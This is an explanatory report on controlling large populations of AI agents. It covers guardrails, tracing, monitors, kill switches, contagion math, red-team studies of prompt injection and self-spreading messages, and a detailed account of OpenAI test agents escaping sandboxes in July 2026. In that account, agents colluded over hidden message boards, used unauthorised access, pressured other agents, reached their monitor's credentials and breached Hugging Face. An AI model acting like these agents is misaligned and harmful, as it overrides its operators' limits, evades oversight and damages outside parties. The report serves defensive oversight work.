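# Kill switches, guardrails and observability for large populations of AI agents

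## What agents, guardrails, observability and kill switches are

An AI agent is a language model that other software runs in a loop, so that it can plan, act through tools such as a web browser or a command line, and observe the results before planning again. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Companies now run thousands of agents at once, and some of those agents start other agents, give them work and exchange messages with them. The people responsible for these agents need guardrails to limit what the agents can do, observability to see what they are doing, and kill switches to halt them when something goes wrong.

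### The loop and the harness

A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while an agent keeps working. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that repeatedly plans how to make progress on a task, acts with the available tools, and observes the outcome. Chess engines and self-driving cars also do this, but language-model agents can take on a wider range of tasks.

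Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug. The model first writes out its reasoning, a text that researchers call the chain of thought, and then writes a request to run the program's tests. It can't run them itself, since a model only produces text. The harness, which is the software around the model, picks up the request, runs the tests and hands the results back as more text for the model to read. The model revises its plan, asks for an edit to a file, reads the outcome, and so on until it reports that it has finished or something ends the run. (Reid and colleagues reserve "harness" for the software that drives the loop and use "scaffold" for the added tools and memory. In common usage the two words overlap, and "harness" can cover both.)

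The model's requests become actions only through the harness, so the harness is an obvious place for an approval step, a recorder or an off switch. But controls there are incomplete, because a separate program that the agent has started on a server can keep running after the harness stops.

Words like "plan" and "autonomy" suggest more than the technical literature means by them. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent plans, they mean that it produces outputs one would associate with planning if they came from a person. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) uses "autonomy" to mean only automation without a human in the loop, not independent volition. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the technology, grades this kind of autonomy from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while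 a human supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put 26% of its own AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026 and none at AL5.

### Instances, sub-agents and populations

A model is a stored file, and an agent is a running instance of it. Each time a harness starts the model on a task, it creates an instance with its own instructions and its own record of what has happened so far. A thousand instances of one model can run at once, each behaving as a distinct entity. Stopping one leaves the others running, and anyone with access to the model can still start more.

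Agents can start instances too. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a job into parts and starts other agents, called sub-agents, to carry out one part each. Coding products already work this way, with several sub-agents working on parts of a programming task in parallel and returning their results to the orchestrator. A sub-agent should generally receive only some of the orchestrator's permissions, and someone has to keep track of it until it ends. One of the failures Reid and colleagues list is that an operator terminates the supervising agent but its sub-agents continue with nobody watching them.

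Agents can also affect one another without any such hierarchy. Two assistants that serve different employees may edit the same document or book over each other in the same calendar without exchanging messages. An agent population therefore includes all the agents running at one time that can affect each other or the same systems, even if nobody meant them to work together.

A population of agents can number in the tens of thousands. In September 2026 Anthropic published a first set of figures on its own operations, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni, 2026). Anthropic counted more than a billion agent decisions that month,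 an average of more than 370 a second.

These are Anthropic's own numbers, and it plans to let outside evaluators verify metrics of this kind. The count of 30,000 covers one platform at one developer and doesn't include how many of those agents exchanged messages. For comparison, about 1,200 agents coordinated in the incident at OpenAI in July 2026.

Ordinary companies seem to be some way behind. Reid and colleagues consulted some industry representatives from Australia and elsewhere in mid-2026 and found that few organisations connect agents to each other on purpose, with coding the main exception.

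### Who governs the agents

Whether a stop can reach every agent depends on who governs them. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation sets every agent's objectives and permissions, controls the network and file systems through which the agents interact, and can in principle halt them all on its own authority. Examples include Anthropic's internal platform, a company's in-house help desk, and a trial in which the telecommunications firm Telstra uses agents to detect and repair network outages. If an outside vendor runs the underlying model, Reid and colleagues treat vendor and customer as jointly deploying one agent, so the setting is still singular, although an effective stop may need both of them.

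Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and accept common rules. Each organisation still controls only its own agents, so stopping every agent in the environment requires either a common rule that provides for it or action by whoever runs the platform.

In open environments, agents meet on the public internet with no common authority. The only shared rules are standards that participants may choose to adopt, and no central party has the authority to enforce a shutdown.

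An organisation can misjudge which of these settings it is in. A firm that builds a customer-service agent for human customers may believe it governs the whole system. But if a customer uses their own agent to talk to it, the system contains an agent that the firm can't inspect or halt. An organisation also enters the federated or open setting if it chooses to deploy agents there, however capable or limited they are.

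### Before, during and after

Guardrails, observability and kill switches differ most clearly in when they do their work.

A guardrail is a limit that applies before or while an agent acts. A company might let a travel-booking agent use only one corporate account, cap its spending per trip, and require a manager's approval for anything above the cap. These limits are in place before the agent does anything wrong, and if they fit the risk, they prevent certain harms from starting. Reid and colleagues call guardrails prevention controls.

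Observability is the ability to work out from recorded data what agents did, why, and on whose instruction. It matters most while the agents are running, although investigators use the same records afterwards. It relies on traces, which are linked records of an agent's steps, tool calls and messages in one task. If a sub-agent deleted a folder at 14:02, a plain log might show only the deletion, while a good trace would also connect it to the message in which the orchestrator requested it, and connect that message to the employee whose request started the job. In a large population nobody can read all the traces, so operators use monitors, which are programs, often language models themselves, that read traces and raise alarms.

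Anthropic reportedly monitors agents' actions both before and after they are executed. An online monitor checks every action, usually within seconds, before the harness executes it. In August, the company blocked about one decision in 47,000, or some 21,000 per billion. The online monitor therefore both observes actions and serves as a guardrail. A separate system examines transcripts afterward and, as Mint reported, flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a human. It is hard to judge how well either system performs from these figures without knowing how many of the blocked actions would have done harm and how many harmful ones went through.

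A kill switch is a mechanism, outside the agent's control, that halts one agent, a group or all of them after something has gone wrong. The term comes from machinery, where an emergency stop aborts an operation as fast as possible, even if that causes damage, while an ordinary shutdown winds things down in order. Safety engineers treat the emergency stop as a complement to fixed guards, such as a cover over a blade, because it works only if a person notices the danger and presses the button.

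The most important part of the definition is "outside the agent's control". A message asking an agent to stop is weaker, because the model has to read it and act on it. A kill switch halts the agent whether or not the model complies, either by ending the process it runs in or by cancelling its credentials, the keys and tokens that let it use other services.

The scope of a stop is how much it halts, which can be a single request, a session, an agent, a group or the whole population. Its stop latency is the time from the first harmful action to the last one after someone orders the stop. This includes the time before anyone notices the problem, so a switch that works instantly still has a long latency if nobody notices for an hour. At the rate Anthropic reported, one minute of latency covers about 22,000 decisions, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

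A related device, the circuit breaker, trips when a measurement crosses a threshold. Reid and colleagues describe an automatic halt, which gains time. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva, in a 2025 essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, instead describe circuit breakers that call in a human, which keeps a person's judgement in the decision.

### Out-of-character behaviour

To notice that something has gone wrong, an operator needs some idea of how the agent would otherwise have behaved. Out-of-character behaviour is behaviour that is unexpected given the agent's task, permissions, intended character or past record.

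The assigned task is the most natural reference point, but it is vague because people write tasks in ordinary language, which an agent may interpret differently from the person who wrote it. Granted permissions are the easiest to check by machine. The intended character is how the developer meant the model to behave in general, such as being honest about what it has done and accepting correction. An agent's own record allows a statistical comparison with last week or last month, but a new sub-agent has no record. The same input also doesn't necessarily lead to the same output every time, as the SIPRI essay notes, so a departure from the record proves little by itself.

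Three cases show how these reference points can disagree.

The first is an honest error, and Reid and colleagues give an example. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney and two nights in a hotel near a conference venue. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as plain text. The booking agent fills the gaps with assumptions that are usually right, that the traveller is an executive and is leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. The mistake is visible only when the booking is compared with what the contractor meant. The agent stayed within its permissions, concealed nothing and did what it had always done, so a monitor that looks for unusual behaviour would probably miss the error. Reid and colleagues propose a guardrail in the form of a structured request with a field for the departure airport, so that the booking agent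 stops and asks if the field is empty.

Suppose the same booking agent reads a hotel's web page on which an attacker has planted instructions to send the traveller's passport details to an outside address, and the agent complies. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The agent may well have permission to read passport details and send email, in which case a permissions check finds nothing wrong. But sending the details conflicts with the agent's task, its intended character and its record. Although the attacker is at fault, the conduct is still out of character, and stopping it is as urgent as if it had originated in the model.

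The hardest case is an agent that oversteps its limits to finish its task. Suppose a coding agent needs data from a system it has no permission to use, finds another team's credential in a shared file, and uses it. The agent has done its task well, and the credential is valid, so checking only those two things would reveal no problem. But the agent has exceeded the permission its operator granted and departed from the character its developer intended. Its record might show a sharp change in behavior, or it might show that the agent has always done this and nobody looked. A monitor that compares the agent's conduct only with its task and its record could therefore miss the violation.

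So no single reference point is enough to detect all three, and the honest error shows that an agent can do harm while behaving exactly as usual. An operator may need to halt such an agent.

Controlling a population of agents involves four steps: limit, observe, detect and stop. Operators set limits before the agents start, so there is less to watch. They record what the agents do and what they send each other. Monitors and people search that record for behavior that looks out of place, and someone with the authority to do so orders a stop. A gap in an early step can weaken the later ones. If nobody recorded the web page that the booking agent read, the monitor can check only the email, which was permitted, and the person with the switch has no reason to use it.

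## Why stopping matters more as agents multiply

A company with ten agents might go years without needing a kill switch, but a company with ten thousand should expect to need one regularly, and the damage will build up faster each time. The calculations below cover how often something goes wrong, how much the agents do before a stop takes effect, and how far bad behaviour can spread between agents. The numbers are invented unless the text names a source.

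### Rare events become routine

Suppose that each time an agent acts, it has a probability p of doing something seriously wrong, such as deleting someone else's files. If the actions are independent, the chance that none of n actions goes wrong is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one bad action is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The expected number of bad actions is np.

Suppose each action an agent takes has a one-in-a-million chance of being bad. Ten agents that each take 100 actions a day take 1,000 in total, so their operator should expect one bad action in about 1,000 days, or nearly three years. Ten thousand agents with the same error rate and pace take a million actions a day. Their operator should expect an average of one bad action a day, and the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%.

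Some real populations make more decisions than this. Anthropic counted a billion in August 2026. At that volume, if one decision in a million were bad, there would be 1,000 bad decisions a month, and even a rate of one in a billion would mean one a month.

Testing can't easily rule out rates this low. If a developer runs n independent trials and sees no failures, the usual 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n, so showing that p is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports harm in 0–5% of the ordinary tasks given to agents, and acknowledges that its sample is too small to resolve very low rates.

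### More agents do more before the stop

Once a failure has begun, the number of harmful actions is roughly the number of agents involved, times the rate at which each one acts, times the stop latency. If 700 agents each act every ten seconds and the last one halts after 30 minutes, they take 126,000 actions. (About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack of July 2026. The rate and the latency here are invented.)

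Ten agents would take 1,800 actions in the same half hour. To limit the 700 agents to 1,800 actions, the operator would have to stop them all within about 26 seconds. So an operator who adds agents without shortening the time it takes to stop them accepts a larger incident, even if each agent is as reliable as before.

The number of actions is only a rough guide to damage. Many of the 126,000 may be failed attempts, or repeats that do no further damage, such as deleting a file that is already gone. A single action can also do most of the harm, for example by publishing a password. Even a very fast stop then prevents little of that harm, and the operator has to rely on guardrails.

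Software has already done large damage in minutes. In the flash crash of 2010, according to the SIPRI essay, high-speed trading programs triggered one another and helped to bring down US share prices. The crash lasted 15 minutes and cost about US$1 trillion. Those programs were far simpler than today's agents, but they reacted to each other faster than people could follow.

### When one agent's behaviour reaches others

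The damage calculation assumed a fixed number of agents were involved, but that number can grow if bad behaviour passes between agents through a message, a shared file or a half-finished job.

Let R be the average number of other agents that each affected agent goes on to affect before somebody isolates it. One agent affects R others, those affect R² more, and the expected total is 1 + R + R² + R³ + …. If R is below 1, the terms shrink and the sum is 1/(1 − R). If R is above 1, the terms grow and the sum has no limit.

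Isolating affected agents faster lowers R, the average number of other agents each one affects, because they have less time to spread their behavior. If each affected agent spreads its behavior to two others an hour, R is two times the number of hours until isolation.

| Time to isolation | R | Expected total affected |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.5 | 2 |
| 20 minutes | 0.67 | 3 |
| 27 minutes | 0.9 | 10 |
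| 29 minutes | 0.97 | 30 |
| 45 minutes | 1.5 | no limit |

In the damage calculation, doubling the latency doubled the harm. In this outbreak, increasing the latency from 20 minutes to 29 multiplies the total by ten, and beyond 30 minutes the outbreak can keep growing.

The size of a real outbreak is limited by the number of agents, although the formula has no limit. In the simplest epidemic model, where agents mix at random and isolated agents stay isolated, an R of 1.5 means that about 42% of outbreaks die out early by chance. The rest reach about 58% of the population. With 10,000 agents, that is about 5,800, compared with an average of three if isolation takes 20 minutes.

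*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) derives the same threshold for a false claim that spreads over a network. If all agents are alike, R is the share of exposed agents that adopt the claim, times the exposure each link carries before the sender drops the claim, times the number of links per agent. Faster correction lowers R, just as faster isolation does. Adding links raises R, unless each sender divides a fixed amount of communication among its links, in which case the number of links doesn't affect the threshold.

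They also ran a small experiment with six instances of the model grok-4.3 on 36 fictional tasks. As the number of links per agent rose from two to four to five, an agent with a false claim passed it directly to 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 others on average. About a third of the exposed agents adopted it at each number of links. On 12 of the tasks, they let the claim spread until it stopped. It reached a fifth of the other agents when each agent had two links, and a third when each had four or five. So even with an R above 1, the claim did not spread to most of the agents, at least in a group this small.

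### Instances of one model fail together

The rare-event calculation assumed that agents fail independently. That is a poor assumption for instances of one model, which all run from the same stored file and share its faults. If a misleading web page fools one instance, it will probably fool most of the others that read it, even if they never communicate.

Correlation doesn't change the expected number of bad actions, but it bunches them. Suppose a trigger occurs once in 1,000 days and sets off 1,000 agents at the same time. The average is still one bad action a day, but the operator sees none for almost three years and then faces 1,000 at once. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n overstates the chance of trouble on an ordinary day and badly understates how large the trouble can be. An operator who has only practised stopping agents one at a time would not be ready to stop 1,000 together.

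Forecasting experiments give some idea of how strong the correlation is. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of two agents on the same model. Ten such agents had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a market made up of all ten was no more accurate than one agent alone. Under the standard formula, N agents whose errors have correlation ρ are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. This never exceeds 1/ρ, which is about 1.5 here, so by this measure ten thousand agents provide hardly more independent judgement than ten.

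Mixing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because all forecasters miss in the same direction when an event surprises everyone. Programming tests give cleaner evidence because a correct answer exists. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarises work by Nogueira and colleagues, who compared twelve models on 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict, and a majority vote of five gave less than half the reliability gain expected from independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make similar mistakes, so the problem may not fade as models improve.

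These studies all measured wrong answers, so it is an inference that harmful actions correlate as strongly, though a reasonable one for instances of a single model.

Shared traits can also protect a population. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune to self-copying messages that spread among instances of several other models. In a population of only that model, those messages would presumably have stopped at the first agent.

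### Experiments on spread

In early demonstrations, researchers designed attacks that could copy themselves. In "Agent Smith", Gu and colleagues (2024) placed a manipulated image in the memory of one simulated agent. The image spread as agents interacted in pairs, and it led each one to ignore its safety training. Lee and Tiwari did something similar with text that year, according to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026).

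Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) tested attacks on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents. The agents ran on several OpenAI models and had accumulated weeks of history. Each agent acted for a person, and a timer activated it every few minutes. The agents posted in a forum, sent each other private messages, and bought and sold goods. The platform already had some guardrails, including a 30-minute delay between posts, limits on tool use, and reputation scores that restricted low-rated agents.

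In one test, the team sent one agent a message that asked for private data and told it to pass the same instructions to another agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, using over 100 model calls that the agents' owners paid for. It stopped only when the agents reached their action limits. The message persisted without multiplying because each agent forwarded it to just one other, so R was about 1.

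In another test, the team manipulated one agent into posting a false accusation against another and nudged a few more to support it. The thread drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents made up corroborating details. An agent that called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" received more downvotes than upvotes.

A small number of agents on the same platform showed early signs of resistance, taking up security habits that nobody had explicitly asked for. One regularly posted warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its language as they refused attacks that had worked before. So caution can spread by the same route as an attack. But Microsoft Research describes no comparison group and doesn't say what share of agents resisted, so it's hard to judge how much effect the manifesto had. The team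 still recommends limits on how far and how fast messages can travel, quarantine for suspected outbreaks, and a reliable way for people to intervene.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) provides the most direct measurement of R so far. It simulated assistants that each worked for a different person, had private memories and were connected only by the documents their users exchanged. The researchers planted instructions in a few documents and recorded which assistants retained the instructions and passed them on. In the larger simulations, with 30 assistants and three planted documents, the instructions reached most of the assistants with every model tested.

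| Model | Share of assistants reached | R, affected early | R, affected later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60–80% | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77–97% | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90–100% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90–100% | 1.6 | 0.7 |

R later fell below 1 because few unaffected assistants remained, not because of any defence. These estimates come from three runs per model, and one assistant that affected 19 others raised the early figure for Kimi-K2.6.

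Transmission also varied widely around the averages. Of the affected assistants, 53% affected nobody else, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. In one run, one document accounted for 22 of 30 affected assistants and was still reaching new readers 41 time steps after its creation. Isolating an agent therefore may not end its influence, as the simple model assumes it does. A stop has to cover what the agents wrote as well as the agents themselves. Otherwise, an operator could halt every affected assistant, clear their memories, and see the outbreak return as soon as one of them opened the document again.

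The spread was fairly slow, at about one new assistant every two time steps, because it depended on how often people shared documents. Agents that message each other directly don't have that limit.

Wu and colleagues studied why an agent that behaves well alone might join in rule-breaking. They told agents to continue partly finished jobs in which an earlier agent had begun to break the rules. Across 20 scenarios and four model set-ups, the agents carried out the prohibited action in 40–95% of cases. When the researchers asked directly for the same harmful result, the rates were 5 to 45 percentage points lower. A safety test that only makes harmful requests could therefore miss much of the risk. However, the researchers used a modified model to generate the rule-breaking histories, and they didn't observe the behaviour spreading further on its own.

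### Can agents keep each other in check?

Agents can catch each other's mistakes as well as pass them on, and a large population has many potential checkers. There is good evidence that this sometimes works. When Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short warning about self-spreading ideas to agents' standing instructions, those agents became almost totally immune. In many cases they also persuaded the affected agent to delete the message from its files.

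But agents have to communicate to check each other's answers, and errors spread over the same links. In an illustrative calculation by Niu and colleagues, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time, and an agent needs answers from 16 others to reach 90% accuracy by majority vote. At the exposure per link that they assume, 16 links keep R below 1 only if agents adopt fewer than about 52% of the false claims that reach them. The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent. Answers from instances of the same model are correlated, so each additional link would improve accuracy less while still spreading errors.

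An attacker can also corrupt the process an agent uses to verify a request. Microsoft Research created three sham agents that each contacted the same victim about a fictitious audit and named the other two as people who could confirm it. Many agents complied after what looked like careful verification.

Having agents check one another is still useful, especially if the checker runs on a different model and gets its information from a different source. These checks are weakest when many similar agents miss the same problem, which is when the operator most needs a way to stop them that doesn't depend on any agent noticing it.

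### Most interactions are harmless

This is true, and the calculations above already assume it. Anthropic's online monitor blocked only about one decision in 47,000. Most bad actions may also be minor. If only one in a thousand is serious, the 10,000 agents in the first example would produce a serious one about every 1,000 days, and at Anthropic's volume there would be about one a month.

The objection has more force against careless use of a stop. If nearly everything the agents do is useful, halting all 10,000 because of one suspicious action wastes a lot of good work. An operator with no narrower option may hesitate, which adds to the latency. This is a reason to have narrow stops as well as broad ones. Human reviewers also struggle to catch rare bad actions in time, and one of the failures Reid and colleagues examine is oversight that saturates before humans can intervene.

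### From the laboratory to deployed systems

The spread calculation is the least well supported of the three, because almost all the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted the first bad message and often tuned it to spread.

Papadopoulos and colleagues give the best reasons for caution about these results. In their simplest setting, agents met in pairs and lost their working context between meetings. They reason that a message spreads there if each affected agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of passing it on in one meeting. Among agents that had copied the message into the file they load at start-up, p was about 55%, so two meetings each would have been enough. The rate fell under more realistic conditions. Harmful messages spread less well than benign ones, and agents with work to do were often distracted from passing the message on. When the team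 built a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for agents, the messages failed to spread, apart from a moderately successful variant that also used conventional malware. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the effect. On the real Moltbook, the team found several attempts but no very successful spread. They call the risk "real but currently limited".

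Later evidence is less reassuring. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the planted instructions spread even though the assistants had ordinary work to do. The researchers had to develop the attack separately for each model, which took 109 trial runs for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna. They gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost. More resistant models seem to make an attack more expensive, but the Luna runs used only about $200 worth of that model's output, which would not deter a serious attacker. The paper also cites an OpenAI report that self-copying instructions emerged during adversarial training of the company's models, with no observed effect outside simulated tool calls.

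Operators need a fast stop whether or not failures spread between agents. Even if R were zero in every deployed system, larger populations would produce rare failures more often, and a shared fault could make hundreds of agents fail at once. Contagion would make the need more urgent, and a stop would also have to reach shared files and messages.

It can be hard to tell the two mechanisms apart even after an incident. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents ended up on the same unauthorised message board. Wu and colleagues point out that the agents might have learned of it from one another through an unnoticed channel, found it independently, or been led there by something in their shared tasks.

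## The July 2026 incident in which 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. People at OpenAI saw warning signs in May, June and early July. OpenAI began halting the agents on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut them out.

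Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers the whole sequence of events. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

### The test

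The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack vulnerable software. Each task identifies a flaw in a program, which the agent must use to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards, including the filters that normally block high-risk hacking, to measure the most its models could do.

Each agent ran in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and wasn't supposed to have any contact with the others. But they could all install software from a shared internal package server. Until OpenAI changed the arrangement on 5–6 July, many agents in training and testing used the same credential to access it.

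Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

### May: notes on a shared server

Agents began to communicate through the package server during training, two months before the attack. On 12 May, an agent needed a file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have it and left a note on the server to ask. Other agents found notes like this the next day and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board. The shared credential already let them write to the server, so they didn't have to break into anything.

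By 26 May, agents had also used the server to reach the internet, which was forbidden. OpenAI reports that around that time an internal team saw an agent using the board and instances of the internet access. The board stayed up, and OpenAI doesn't say which team it was or whom the team told.

A stop in late May might have prevented more than any later one, because the research model was in training while the board existed. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind that model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded the behaviour. However, agents also improvised channels in rare cases while OpenAI was training other models, so closing this board might not have been enough.

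### 27 June: an alert without a stop

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the package server. The next day, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other systems.

The incident was detected within about a day, and the responders understood much of what was happening. But the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

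OpenAI doesn't explain that advice. One possible reason is that the agents were taking a hacking test, so an alert about hacking may have seemed normal. Their conduct was out of character only in that it exceeded their permissions, which didn't include using the package server's administrator account or talking to other agents.

The agents kept their access for another eight days, during which they gained the ability to run their own code on the server and used the board to share credentials and results. A stop on 27 June would have prevented most of this. It wouldn't by itself have protected Hugging Face, because the attack came from runs that OpenAI started on 7 July. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would also have had to keep the evaluation off until it had dealt with the reasons the agents were breaking out.

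### 5 July: the wrong scope

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the package server. The next day, responders found unauthorised accounts on it and other signs that someone had taken it over. They shut the server down and revoked the agents' credentials. Early on 6 July they brought up a clean replacement, which erased the old messages. Over those two days they also blocked the routes they knew the agents had used. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

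This stop was fast but affected only one server. The same models then resumed the same tasks, some of them impossible, and could still reach the replacement server. Keeping the evaluations off would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response, who could have made that decision, weren't aware of the message board or of how much the communication between agents mattered. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it again on 27 June. They treated it as a compromised server and repaired it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company also treated the attack itself mainly as a security problem at first, and only later as a case of models resorting to strategies that their developers didn't want.

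### 8–13 July: a new board and the attack

Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the replacement server came online. That afternoon, some of them found a new way to leave each other messages. Around 23:00, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible started what became the main message board. It didn't know about the earlier board, so agents had the idea independently at least twice. Other agents then found the main board while exploring the server. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

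Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. These agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, an agent extracted internal data from Hugging Face's servers, and by 16:07 agents could run their own commands there. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to holding administrator access across several of the company's computing clusters. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

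OpenAI had the evidence on its own systems throughout. The board was on its server, and the agents wrote openly in their chains of thought about what they were doing. But OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on its internal coding agents rather than on research runs. The company reports no alert of its own between 8 July and 19 July, though it claims that its current monitor would have caught the activity more than a day before the breach.

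Stopping the agents on 10 July would have prevented the breach. A stop at noon on 11 July would have come after they had obtained some of Hugging Face's internal credentials, but four hours before they could run commands on its servers.

Two events interrupted the attack, and neither seems to have been a decision by OpenAI to stop it. In one, around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents ended at the same moment, including all 11 that an AI classifier had ranked as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, but they don't know what it was. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents went on collecting credentials that afternoon and downloaded source code early on 13 July.

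Hugging Face then cut off access on 13 July. Some of the remaining agents noticed that their credentials had stopped working. Wijk and colleagues give the examples of one agent that assumed the service was overloaded and waited, and another that told the board its line of work was dead.

### 19–29 July: detection and containment

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the company had already gone to the police without knowing that OpenAI's models were responsible. It did know that the attacker was "an autonomous AI agent system", a description quoted in Metz's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

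A stop by then would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it would have prevented a second compromise, this time of OpenAI's own infrastructure. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator access. The material, like the planted documents in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, was still dangerous after most of the agents that wrote it had gone.

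An alert came that day, but the agents kept advancing while people investigated it. OpenAI gives these times:

| 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual account activity |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors |
| 15:59 | Agents take control of the machine on which the package server runs |
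| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
| 17:00 | Agents control part of the live evaluation system |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |

The responders took five and a half hours from the alert to make the first stop. By then, more than 11 days had passed since the agents returned to the internet on 8 July, and only about 2% of that time came after the alert. A faster kill switch would have done little for Hugging Face without earlier detection. But during those five and a half hours on 19 July, the agents reached credentials belonging to the system that was monitoring them.

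During the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running and cut network access for research workloads. It also compared findings with Hugging Face. Two of the credentials that OpenAI had found among the agents' files were ones that Hugging Face had replaced during its own response, so the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

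Stopping every copy of the research model took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving its model family was shut down. Two days later, OpenAI ended all training and use of the model and others derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down one more version from the same family, which it had missed because little was using it. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company. It also expects staff to pause the activity behind any serious alert they can't clear within 30 minutes.

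### How the agents divided the work

No person assigned any of this work, and no single agent ran it. But one agent became a major coordinator on 9 July, after it took over notes from the agent that had started the main board. It gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced to this coordinator.

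The best-known coordinator's share of all assignments fell from about 20% at first to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became more active. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face and sorted agents into specialised "lanes". An operator who found and stopped the best-known coordinator on 9 July would probably have delayed the work, but plenty of other agents could have replaced it.

The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could own a file or a task, and others could call for a hold, a stop or a veto. These rules sometimes restrained the agents. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the first agent dropped it. In another case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky step and went ahead when none came.

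Some agents gave up their own chance of success for the group. Coordinators assigned "recruiters" to find agents with little computing budget left and persuade them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. The recruiters sometimes pressured them heavily. The other agents learned things from these experiments that no agent could have found out alone. A monitor that assumed each agent was pursuing only its own task would have had trouble interpreting this behavior.

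### Why so few agents held back

Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Many had written in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

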